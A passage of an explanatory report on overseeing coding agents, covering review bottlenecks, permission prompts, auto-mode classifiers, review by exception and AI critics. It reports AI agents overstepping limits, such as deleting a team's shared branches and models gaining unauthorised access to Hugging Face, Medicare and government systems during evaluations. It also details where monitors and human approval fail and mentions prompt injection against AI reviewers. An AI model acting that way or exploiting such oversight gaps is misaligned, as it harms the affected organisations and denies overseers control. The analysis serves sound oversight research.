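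A shortage of tasks could also explain the small rise in finished work. If the shop's managers think of only ten improvements a month, agents cannot finish more than ten. But a shortage would not make reviews slower or cause reviewers to send more code back.

Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp when AI multiplies their output. After reading the study, he withdrew the claim, and he now thinks the typical firm responds by "reading harder". The labour estimates support his withdrawal better than his new view. Firms' coding labour fell by 22.7 per cent, while their review labour rose by 43.4 per cent and lines of code rose by 44 per cent. Reviewers therefore seem to have put about as much work into each line as before, although this comparison is rough because it combines separate estimates, each with its own margin of error. If it is about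 right, people are reading more code with the same care, and much of the extra review time consists of waiting and further rounds of correction.

The same care may not be enough if the code is worse, as it is in Chen and Stratton's model. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so there is little sign of harm so far. Woodruff takes this to mean that reviewers are catching the additional faults. He also points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the study has no data on outages. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed did describe outages from AI-generated changes, after which the engineer's company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code.

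AI review tools have not removed the review queue. Although 79.1 per cent of the firms had adopted them, people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments. These figures do not show whether the queue would have been longer without the tools.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the same pattern in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools. Together, the tools increased commits (saved changes) by 180 per cent, but projects by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Those could include deciding what to build as well as reviewing code, so the direct measurements of review time at the Jellyfish firms are better evidence about review.

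### Who does the extra reading

Harjot Gill, who runs the AI code review company CodeRabbit, told VentureBeat that product managers used to filter requests because engineers' time was expensive. Now anyone can turn an idea into code, he said, so "review is the only gate left". Gill has an interest in saying this because his company sells review tools, but code has become cheaper to produce. An employee can get a thousand lines from an agent with a one-sentence request, and a colleague then has to read them.

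Open-source projects are especially exposed to this because anyone, including a stranger, can propose changes to their code. Scientific American reports that some have seen a rise in low-quality AI-driven submissions, which take up their core developers' time. Engineers inside companies can also end up helping co-workers finish software made by "vibe coding", or describing a program to an AI system and accepting the result with little reading.

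CodeRabbit also sponsored a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45 per cent of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and only 14 per cent said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

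Nearly half of respondents (47 per cent) said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote. A person may still read a change after the agent does, so the figure does not measure how many AI-written changes merge unread. But a reviewer who sees that an agent has found no problems has a reason to read less carefully. If the person reads only lightly, the change has two approvals, but the agent's review may be the only real check, and the agent may repeat its own mistakes.

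### How many faults reviewers find

Bug reports and review comments record only the faults that somebody noticed. To measure how many reviewers miss a fault, a researcher has to plant one and see who finds it.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review code that didn't properly check users' input. Such a flaw can let an attacker type a database command into a form and have the program run it. Some participants who missed the flaw at first found it after the researchers warned them it existed, a warning that reviewers don't get in ordinary work. But 60 participants, or 41 per cent, could not find it even with the warning.

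If two reviewers each independently missed 41 per cent of such faults, only about 17 per cent would get past both (0.41 × 0.41). Real pairs would probably do worse, because a fault that is hard for one person to see is often hard for another.

In a later experiment, *Less Is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them much more likely to find security holes. Also giving them a checklist did not improve the results significantly further. Reviewers may therefore miss some security holes because their attention is elsewhere rather than because they lack the ability to find them, and a company can influence that attention with little effort.

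Both experiments predate today's coding agents, so the rates are only a rough guide to how people review AI-written code. Reviewers may be more suspicious of an agent than of a colleague. But an agent's code tends to look tidy and consistent even where it is wrong, so reviewers lose one of the clues they have relied on to spot mistakes.

### The argument for ending mandatory human review

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, thinks companies should stop requiring a person to review every code change. He draws on existing studies and presents no new experiment. He argues that AI agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply and quickly than people, that a human reviewer of agent-written code provides no real assurance, and that human review cannot keep up with the amount of code agents produce. He concludes that an independent agent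 should approve most changes, and that people should step in only when the agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses a set threshold of risk.

Monperrus supports the first premise with SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source projects. The share that AI systems could solve rose from about 1.7 per cent with an early version of GPT-4 to more than 80 per cent. He adds that an agent can keep the full file, the tests and the code's history in view at once, and works equally carefully at any hour. These are real advantages, but a system solves a SWE-bench problem when its fix passes the project's tests, and a reviewer is there largely to notice what the tests miss. Monperrus also cites studies in which AI review comments were about as good as those of trained people on much of the material. He does not give the share of faults that either agents or people find, which is the comparison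 most needed to support his conclusion.

Spreading knowledge through a team is harder to hand over to agents than finding faults in code. Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations and update the documentation whenever a change merges, which may well be better than a hurried remark from a colleague. But an explanation spreads knowledge only if someone reads and absorbs it, and review requires at least one person to try. He lists keeping the team aware of what is changing among the four purposes of review, but offers no separate argument that agents can do it. He concedes that informal conversation may suffer, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

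This matters for his own proposal because the people he keeps for difficult cases will need to know the code. At the firms in the Jellyfish study, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8 per cent of reviews. If engineers stop reading routine changes, fewer of them will be familiar with the code when an agent refers a difficult case to them.

Responsibility raises a similar difficulty. Monperrus would keep a named person for regulated code where someone must be legally accountable, and would govern agent approvals elsewhere like any other automated check. That can work if a particular manager decides which changes agents may approve and answers for the decision. This is more honest than asking an engineer to sign for forty changes they had no time to read, which does little more than provide someone to blame. But the manager needs to know how often the agent is wrong and be able to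 withdraw its permission.

The planted-fault experiments give some support to the second premise, that human review gives no assurance. Monperrus argues that a model can write hundreds of plausible lines with subtle errors that nobody will see in a diff, and that reviewers therefore approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. For the last claim he cites a paper from 2015, before coding agents existed. But in the more recent Jellyfish data, reviewers wrote more comments and sent more code back, which suggests that, at least at the average firm, they were not simply approving whatever they were given. In the 2021 experiment, 59 per cent of participants found the security hole, with or without the warning. That rate is too low for a company to rely on review alone, but high enough for review to be useful as an additional check.

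Human review seems more likely to gain independence than to lose it when an agent writes the code, because a person differs more from the agent than another copy of the agent does. Monperrus thinks it loses independence, but accepts that models of the same family may share blind spots. If an AI reviewer catches 80 of 100 faults and a person then finds 40 per cent of the remaining 20, 12 get through. If a second copy of the AI reviewer finds only 2 of the 20, because it tends to miss what the first copy missed, 18 get through. In this example the person adds more than the second copy despite being the weaker reviewer overall. Monperrus proposes using several different models and requiring them to agree, which would help to the extent that their mistakes differ.

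He acknowledges two other weaknesses of AI reviewers. They can approve a faulty change without giving any sign of doubt, and an attacker can hide instructions to them in the code itself (prompt injection), which has no complete defence. The first weakness undermines part of his plan, because an agent that misses a problem will not report uncertainty about it, so no person will check. A fixed rule, such as requiring human approval for every change to payment code, is safer because it applies however confident the agent is.

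The third premise is the strongest. Under Amdahl's law, review should become the bottleneck as agents speed up, and Chen and Stratton have measured this happening. In their simulation of the years to 2031, Woodruff reports, software output rises by 57.8 per cent and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341.4 per cent if review speeds up as fast as coding. These figures depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions, but executives who see them will want faster review. Woodruff sees a danger that this pressure will weaken review, for example if companies let one model approve another's work.

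However, the third premise shows only that people cannot read all the code. Their review may still be useful where they do it, and a company can also have its agents write less. Monperrus adds that the costs of mandatory review already exceed its benefits for routine changes. He has a figure for the cost, the 10 to 15 per cent of working hours that developers spend on review, but none for the losses that human review still prevents. Those losses would vary enormously between changes. If a review costs $50 of an engineer's time and has a one in a thousand chance of preventing a $100,000 loss, it is worth $100 on average and the company should pay for it. The same review would not be worth $50 for a change to the colour of a button. Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk changes, so much of the practical disagreement is about how many changes count as high-risk and who decides.

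### Whether reviewers will keep the skill

Even a small number of human reviewers must learn to find faults in code, and most engineers learned this by writing code and fixing it when it broke. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic tested what happens when AI takes over some of that practice.

In one experiment, 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python were asked to complete short tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) they did not know, for programs that do several things at once. A random half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the concepts they had just used, which also asked them to read code and find errors in it. The AI group scored 50 per cent on average and the other group 67 per cent, with the widest gap on questions about errors. The AI group finished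 slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Participants who had the assistant write everything tended to do badly on the quiz, whereas those who asked it to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had written, did much better. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these ways of working, so the more curious participants might have learned more anyway. Shen told Scientific American that people should use AI to deepen their thinking, not to avoid it.

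The experiment was small and measured learning within a single session, but it shows that someone can produce working code with AI and come away less able to explain why similar code fails, which a reviewer has to do. A company that gives all its routine work to agents may have few people able to check that work in a few years. The experiment does not show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have, or how a beginner would fare after a year.

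### What makes a change reviewable

The evidence so far points to some practical conditions for meaningful review. Each change should be small enough for a reader to keep in mind and should come with a statement of what it is supposed to do, since reviewers can't otherwise tell whether the code does what was intended. Someone other than the code's author should write the important tests. If an agent has misunderstood the task, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and the code will pass them. The reviewer should already know that part of the program, have time set aside for reviewing, and have the authority to refuse a change without being punished for the delay.

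Suppose the shop wants to give refunds as store credit, and its agent submits the whole feature as one pull request of 1,000 lines. Most of the lines only move existing refund code into a new file, but one line contains a fault. A customer uses a $20 voucher to buy goods priced at $100, pays $80, and then returns an item priced at $50. They should get $40 in credit because they paid 80 per cent of the listed price, but the code gives them $50. The agent's own test also checks for $50, so it passes.

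A reviewer could easily miss this among 1,000 lines. The engineer who assigned the work could instead ask the agent to submit it in five parts, one after another:

| Part | Lines | What the reviewer has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Move the existing refund code, changing nothing else | 600 | The program behaves exactly as before, and all the old tests still pass |
| Add a place in the database to record store credit | 50 | Existing records are safe, and the shop can undo the change |
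| Calculate how much credit to give | 120 | The amount is right for discounts, partial returns and repeated requests |
| Connect the calculation to the customer's account page, switched off | 220 | Only the right customer can claim the credit, and only once |
| Switch the feature on for a few customers | 10 | Staff can see errors and switch it off again |

The third part now has 120 lines and a stated rule that a customer never gets back more than they paid for an item. A colleague who handles refunds writes a test from that rule before seeing the agent's code. The test fails because the code refunds $50 instead of $40, so nobody has to find the fault by reading the code. The reviewer can then focus on what the test does not cover, such as a customer who returns the same item twice. The 600 lines of moved code need much less thought, provided the agent changed nothing else, which a tool can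 largely confirm.

Splitting a feature into five pull requests can mean five waits for a reviewer, and waits have been getting longer. Some faults also appear only when the parts are combined. The calculation and the account page might each be correct, but if the page repeats a request after a lost connection, the customer could receive the credit twice. One person therefore has to review the plan for all five parts at the start and try the complete feature at the end.

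None of this helps if changes arrive faster than people can read them. If six engineers at the shop each review for two hours a day, and a typical change takes half an hour, they can review 24 changes a day. If agents open 40 a day, the queue grows by 16 a day, or 80 in a working week. To keep up, the shop could add eight hours of review a day, send low-risk changes elsewhere, or limit its agents to 24 changes a day. Woodruff would have developers generate half as much code, cap the size of each change, and read their own agents' work before asking a colleague to.

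Reviewers could also clear the queue by skimming, and Woodruff warns that on a manager's dashboard this looks the same as a real improvement. A company can tell the two apart by occasionally planting a known fault in a change, as Braz and colleagues did, and counting how often reviewers find it before it is removed.

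## Approving the actions of AI agents, one by one and by exception

By the time anyone reviews an agent's code, the agent may have run hundreds of commands, and some of these can do damage that leaves no trace in the code. If the online shop's agent deletes a table of customer addresses while testing its refund fix, the pull request may still contain a good fix. To prevent such damage, someone or something has to check the agent's actions before they take effect.

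### The permission prompt

The usual check is a permission prompt. When the agent wants to run a command, the program pauses, shows the user the exact command and waits for them to approve or reject it. If they reject it, the agent has to find another way or ask what they want. This puts the user in the loop at every step, and they may make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

For a long time, Claude Code asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 per cent of these prompts. By August the share was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company worries about approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to the prompts.

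By August, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off the approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands typed to the computer, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. A safer way to avoid the prompts is a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent cannot reach anything valuable. But someone has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do, and giving the agent internet access breaks the isolation.

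### Why an approval rate proves little

An approval rate of 93 per cent is compatible with perfect review, even though it sounds careless. If agents make 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and users refuse 70, those refusals could include all 10 harmful requests.

| How users choose the 70 refusals | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
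| They recognise every harmful request, and are sometimes overcautious | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| They refuse at random | 0.7 on average | 9.3 on average | 69.3 on average |

Both groups of users have the same approval rate, but when refusals are random, there is nearly an even chance that all ten harmful requests get through.

The rise in the approval rate from 93 to 97 per cent is just as hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or the agents may have made fewer requests that deserved a refusal. Even at 97 per cent, users refuse 30 requests in 1,000, which could include every harmful one if there were 10. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click reflexively. This is plausible, but the rate alone is not enough to establish it.

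In the same data, by comparison, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than commands are dangerous, and users who reject a plan may only want to change a detail. Still, people evidently do push back on some kinds of request. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a command may be a line of code whose effect depends on files the user has never opened.

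To find out whether approval prompts protect anyone, a company needs to know what share of harmful requests people refuse and how serious the ones they approve are. It also needs to know what share of harmless requests they refuse, because refusing everything would stop all the harmful requests but also all the useful work. To measure the share of harmful requests refused, the company has to find the ones people approved. An auditor could reread a random sample of approved requests, but if one in 10,000 is harmful, they would have to read about 10,000 to find one. The company could get the measurement with much less work by planting harmful requests, as Braz and colleagues planted faults in code.

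### Testing people with planted commands

Anthropic ran a test of this kind before auto mode replaced the prompts as the default for many users. In auto mode, an AI classifier decides whether each potentially risky action may go ahead. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but the agent's explanations are withheld so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did nothing, and the vendor recorded the tester's choice. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The published counts imply this breakdown:

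| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers as a second check would have helped very little. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, which would have raised the share caught from 89 to 89.6 per cent. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, but they tended to miss the same commands.

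The testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Some of the decline could reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

The study probably makes people look worse than they are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. An engineer at the shop who sees a command naming the live payments database has a much stronger reason to stop. Anthropic also benefits from a result that favours fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. Even so, only a very large correction for these weaknesses would turn 13.6 per cent into a rate that anyone should rely on.

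Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A model graded each one for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the task was.

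The classifier also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's March tests, it blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, but it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own computer, but the agent starts deleting those the whole team shares.

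Users know best what they meant, so asking them is most valuable here. When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review risky changes to live systems themselves. It conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

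### Why attention fails when little goes wrong

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), decades before coding agents existed. She wrote that designers of industrial plants and aircraft considered people unreliable but still relied on them to take over when the machine failed. Sterz and colleagues see the same awkwardness in AI oversight. Bainbridge drew on research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators also lose practice at the work they may suddenly have to do. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or weighs more factors, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

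A reliable system makes this worse, because people who keep finding nothing wrong come to see checking as a waste of time. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, someone who approves everything unread will be right 999 times out of 1,000. They save a few seconds each time, and may work for weeks before the habit causes them any trouble.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experimental evidence on two related problems in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias leads people who receive advice from a machine to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow a wrong recommendation even when they could see evidence against it. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Practice does not cure complacency,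 and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias, which also affects teams.

Those findings suggest that it would not be enough for the shop to hire more experienced engineers, warn them about automation bias or have two people share the job. It might do better to stop asking engineers to approve commands while they are busy with other work, but companies adopt agents to free their engineers for that work.

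In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use in their decisions, and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies can do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use and by shifting responsibility from the agency that chose it to the official who works with it. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public would then have a chance to review the decision.

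The permission prompt falls well short of Green's standard, since people in the best available experiment stopped about one dangerous command in seven. Anthropic's response is to let a classifier make most of the decisions. By Green's argument, an agent may instead be unfit for a task if the only thing that made it acceptable was a person who cannot do the checking. The shop could do both, using a classifier for everyday commands and giving the agent no access to the payments database. Green was writing about governments, where a wrong decision can take away someone's liberty or benefits, so his standard may be too demanding for a developer's test files, but it seems about right for customers' money.

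### What experienced users do instead

Users who approve less may still be supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of Claude Code use and found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often. The study counted interruptions by turn, a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user steps in. Experienced users interrupted in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

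Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and intervening when something goes wrong (on the loop). Some of the increase in interruptions is probably an automatic result of approving fewer steps, because a user who sees every command can refuse it at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have supervised it differently from the start.

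The reasons for interrupting suggest that users did so more to steer the work than to stop something dangerous. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had already received enough help. Like an approval rate, an interruption rate does not show how many of the turns that needed an interruption got one.

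Agents also pause to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent treats a task as unclear, but it helps less with mistakes like the branch deletion, where the agent takes a vague instruction as permission and doesn't ask.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, where approving each step becomes impractical. Only 0.8 per cent of all the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a tool asked for approval only for those, a user who now gets 1,000 prompts would get about eight, and might read them. But Claude classified the actions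 without seeing what happened afterwards, and a tool would have to recognise an irreversible action in advance. Whether a deleted file can be recovered, for example, depends on whether someone made a backup, and people may wrongly assume that someone did.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found little sign that those who review code carefully take the same care with permission prompts. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real one.

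Respondents scrutinised some types of action more than others. About 36 per cent often gave quick approval to requests for access to the internet or other connected services, and 21 per cent did so for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files. Quick approval may often be sensible for internet access, since most visits to a web page do no harm, but it is harder to defend for sensitive files.

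Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could physically injure someone, or cause medical or operational harm, also reported more approvals without close review than other respondents, for six of the seven types of action.

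These results do not show that learning about incidents makes people careless. Those who follow security news may be more honest about their habits, and "often" means different things to different people. The sample was not representative, and Wu and colleagues discarded more than half of the submissions, mostly because respondents finished suspiciously fast. But the result fits the research on automation bias, in which knowing about the problem does little to prevent it.

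Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four kinds of action without careful review, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Perhaps these developers are more careful people, or perhaps a diff gives them something concrete to look at before they approve. If the diff itself helps, a prompt could show the consequences of a command as well as its text. "This will delete 4,312 customer records, and there is no backup" is much easier to judge than a line of database code.

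Only 20 per cent of respondents kept or audited a log of their agents' actions, so most would have trouble finding out later what they had approved. When asked what would make them grant more autonomy, more than half of those who answered wanted agents with firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo those actions. All of these make oversight less dependent on a person noticing a problem at the right moment.

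### Review by exception at Anthropic

Even attentive employees could not approve every action in a company with thousands of agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that, by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take non-technical staff half their working week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that, in the same study, agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Without that waiting, the same sessions could finish in a fifth of the time, which gives a company a strong reason to stop requiring approval.

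In the alternative, review by exception, automatic systems check everything, block what looks clearly dangerous and pass a small number of cases to people. Anthropic described its own arrangement in the September 2026 measurements that included its automation index. In August, its agents made over a billion decisions, with about 30,000 agents running at once. Automatic checks blocked about one decision in 47,000. Monitoring systems flagged about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and about 50 priority cases reached people.

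Blocking one decision in 47,000 means about 21,000 blocked decisions in the month, or nearly 700 a day. If the 50 cases are a weekly number, like the flags, people see one flagged transcript in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent. The agents make a billion decisions a month, or about 226 million a week, so people see roughly one case for every 4.5 million decisions. A case can contain many decisions, but even if each contained 1,000, people would see about 0.02 per cent of the total.

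Having people approve every decision is not a realistic alternative. At ten seconds each, a billion decisions would take about 2.8 million hours, a month's work for more than 17,000 full-time reviewers. Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees. Ten seconds is also too short to meaningfully review anything complicated.

Reviewers can examine the 50 priority cases much more thoroughly. At two hours each, three reviewers could handle a week's worth, with time to read the transcript, ask the engineer what they had wanted and decide what to change. They would also expect to find problems, which makes it easier to stay alert than it is for someone reviewing a fiftieth harmless command.

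This arrangement can automatically block an action that looks dangerous by itself, such as an attempt to delete a shared database. Human review can also reveal a pattern within one transcript, such as an agent repeatedly exceeding its instructions, but the agent may have finished by then. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the automatic block is a control and the human review is mostly oversight.

Review by exception is much less likely to catch harm made up of steps that each look ordinary, especially if several agents carry them out and no single transcript contains the whole sequence. It will also tend to miss mistakes that resemble good work, such as a flawed experiment with a convincing write-up. Ranking the cases matters almost as much as flagging them. If the system wrongly gives low priority to one in 1,000 flagged transcripts, it misranks about 100 a week, twice as many as people read.

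The rate of blocked decisions is as ambiguous as the approval rate on a permission prompt. Assuming every block was correct, the checks stopped 85 per cent of harmful decisions if one decision in 40,000 was harmful, but only 8.5 per cent if one in 4,000 was. Bainbridge raised this difficulty with alarms in 1983 when she asked who would notice if the alarm system itself stopped working properly. An operator who has trusted the alarm for months is unlikely to notice.

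People could look for misses by reading unflagged transcripts chosen at random. If they read 300 and found nothing wrong, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent were bad. But in a million transcripts, almost 10,000 could still be bad. Random reading is therefore good at finding common failures but not rare ones. To test whether rare failures are caught, the company would again have to plant known problems.

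These tests will need to be repeated regularly, because monitoring may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) tracked the properties of AI systems that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

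### When people noticed the incidents of 2026

The sooner a person learns of an exception, the more they can still do about it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had gained access to the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an evaluation. Anthropic then searched the records of its past evaluations, and on 30 July its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations' systems.

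Anthropic already had the transcripts that revealed these incidents, and another company's announcement prompted it to search them. By then it was too late to prevent the access, but Anthropic could still change how it ran its tests, and it urged other laboratories to search their own records.

Later reviews found less serious cases, some involving websites of US federal, state and local agencies. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the cases' real-world impact as minimal. The company had notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. An agency that learns of a weakness this way can fix it before someone else finds it, so oversight can help even when control has failed.

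Australia's government waited longer, until September 2026, to learn that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor. If they had been serious, a warning in June might have allowed officials to limit the damage and alert patients promptly, whereas by September they would mostly have been finding out what had already happened.

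## AI systems that help people review code

One way to notice faults sooner is to have another AI system look for them. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from AI. In code review, an AI critic reads a change and comments on possible faults, and a person decides whether each comment is right. This works only if judging a criticism is easier than finding the fault.

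McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, illustrate this with a function that should open a file only if it is in a folder called "safedir". Slightly simplified, the code is:

```python
def open_file(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return open(full_path)
    raise PermissionError("Not allowed")
```

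The function works out the file's full address, checks that it starts with "/safedir" and opens the file. The critic flagged this check as insecure, partly because another folder could have a similar name. For example, "/safedir-old/customers.txt" also starts with "/safedir", so the function would open a file from the wrong folder. The code looks right and would pass most tests, so a reviewer might miss the problem, but can confirm it in seconds once it is flagged.

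Other criticisms are much harder to check. If a critic warns that the online shop will charge a customer twice when two computers respond in an unusual order, the reviewer may need hours to find out whether that can happen, and may accept the warning without checking it.

### OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment

McAleese and colleagues worked at OpenAI, which had a practical reason to want such a critic. The company trained ChatGPT partly by having people rate its answers and steering the model towards highly rated ones. If raters overlook a fault and rate the code highly, training makes the model more likely to write faulty code.

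To train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. To keep the bugs from being too obvious, the contractors had to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used these rankings to train the model.

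CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around 50 minutes on each review. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and they expect some people could outperform the models.

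CriticGPT also raised many more false alarms than people did. Some of its comments described nonexistent bugs, and others were trivial. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a spurious claim. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some but less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. The people therefore helped mostly by filtering out bad criticism, which is their role in scalable oversight.

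In another test, OpenAI ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic objected to an answer, a person reviewed it again using the critic's comments, and in 24 per cent of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6 per cent of the time. The critic was evidently good at choosing which answers deserved another look, although about three in four of its objections did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

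The code in these experiments was short, and the critic never had to explore a whole program. Reviewers at companies deal with much larger changes, and the faults may be spread over several files.

### How many faults AI reviewers catch now

Anthropic tested its automated Claude reviewer on past code changes and estimated that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. The checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third would be a considerable gain. Anthropic does not say how many false alarms the reviewer would also have raised, which matters because a reviewer can catch more real bugs simply by objecting more often, as CriticGPT showed.

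Newer models do badly at telling correct code from faulty code on their own. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to review code that agents had written for real open-source projects. Each model judged 1,090 faulty pieces of code and a correct version of each by the same agent, and could write and run its own tests. Checked against the results of hidden tests, the models' verdicts were right 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

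Seven models were lenient and accepted between 77 and 95 per cent of the faulty code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected between 41 and 58 per cent of the correct code. No model's rejection rate for faulty code was more than 15 percentage points above its rate for correct code. If a strict model reviewed 100 changes, 10 of them faulty, and rejected half of the correct ones, it would therefore reject 45 correct changes and at most six or seven faulty ones. A person would then have to work out which rejections were right.

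This test was demanding because the agents had already declared the faulty code finished, so many obvious mistakes were probably gone. It also scored a single verdict on each piece of code, whereas scalable oversight relies on comments that a person can check. A model might give a poor verdict but still make a useful comment.

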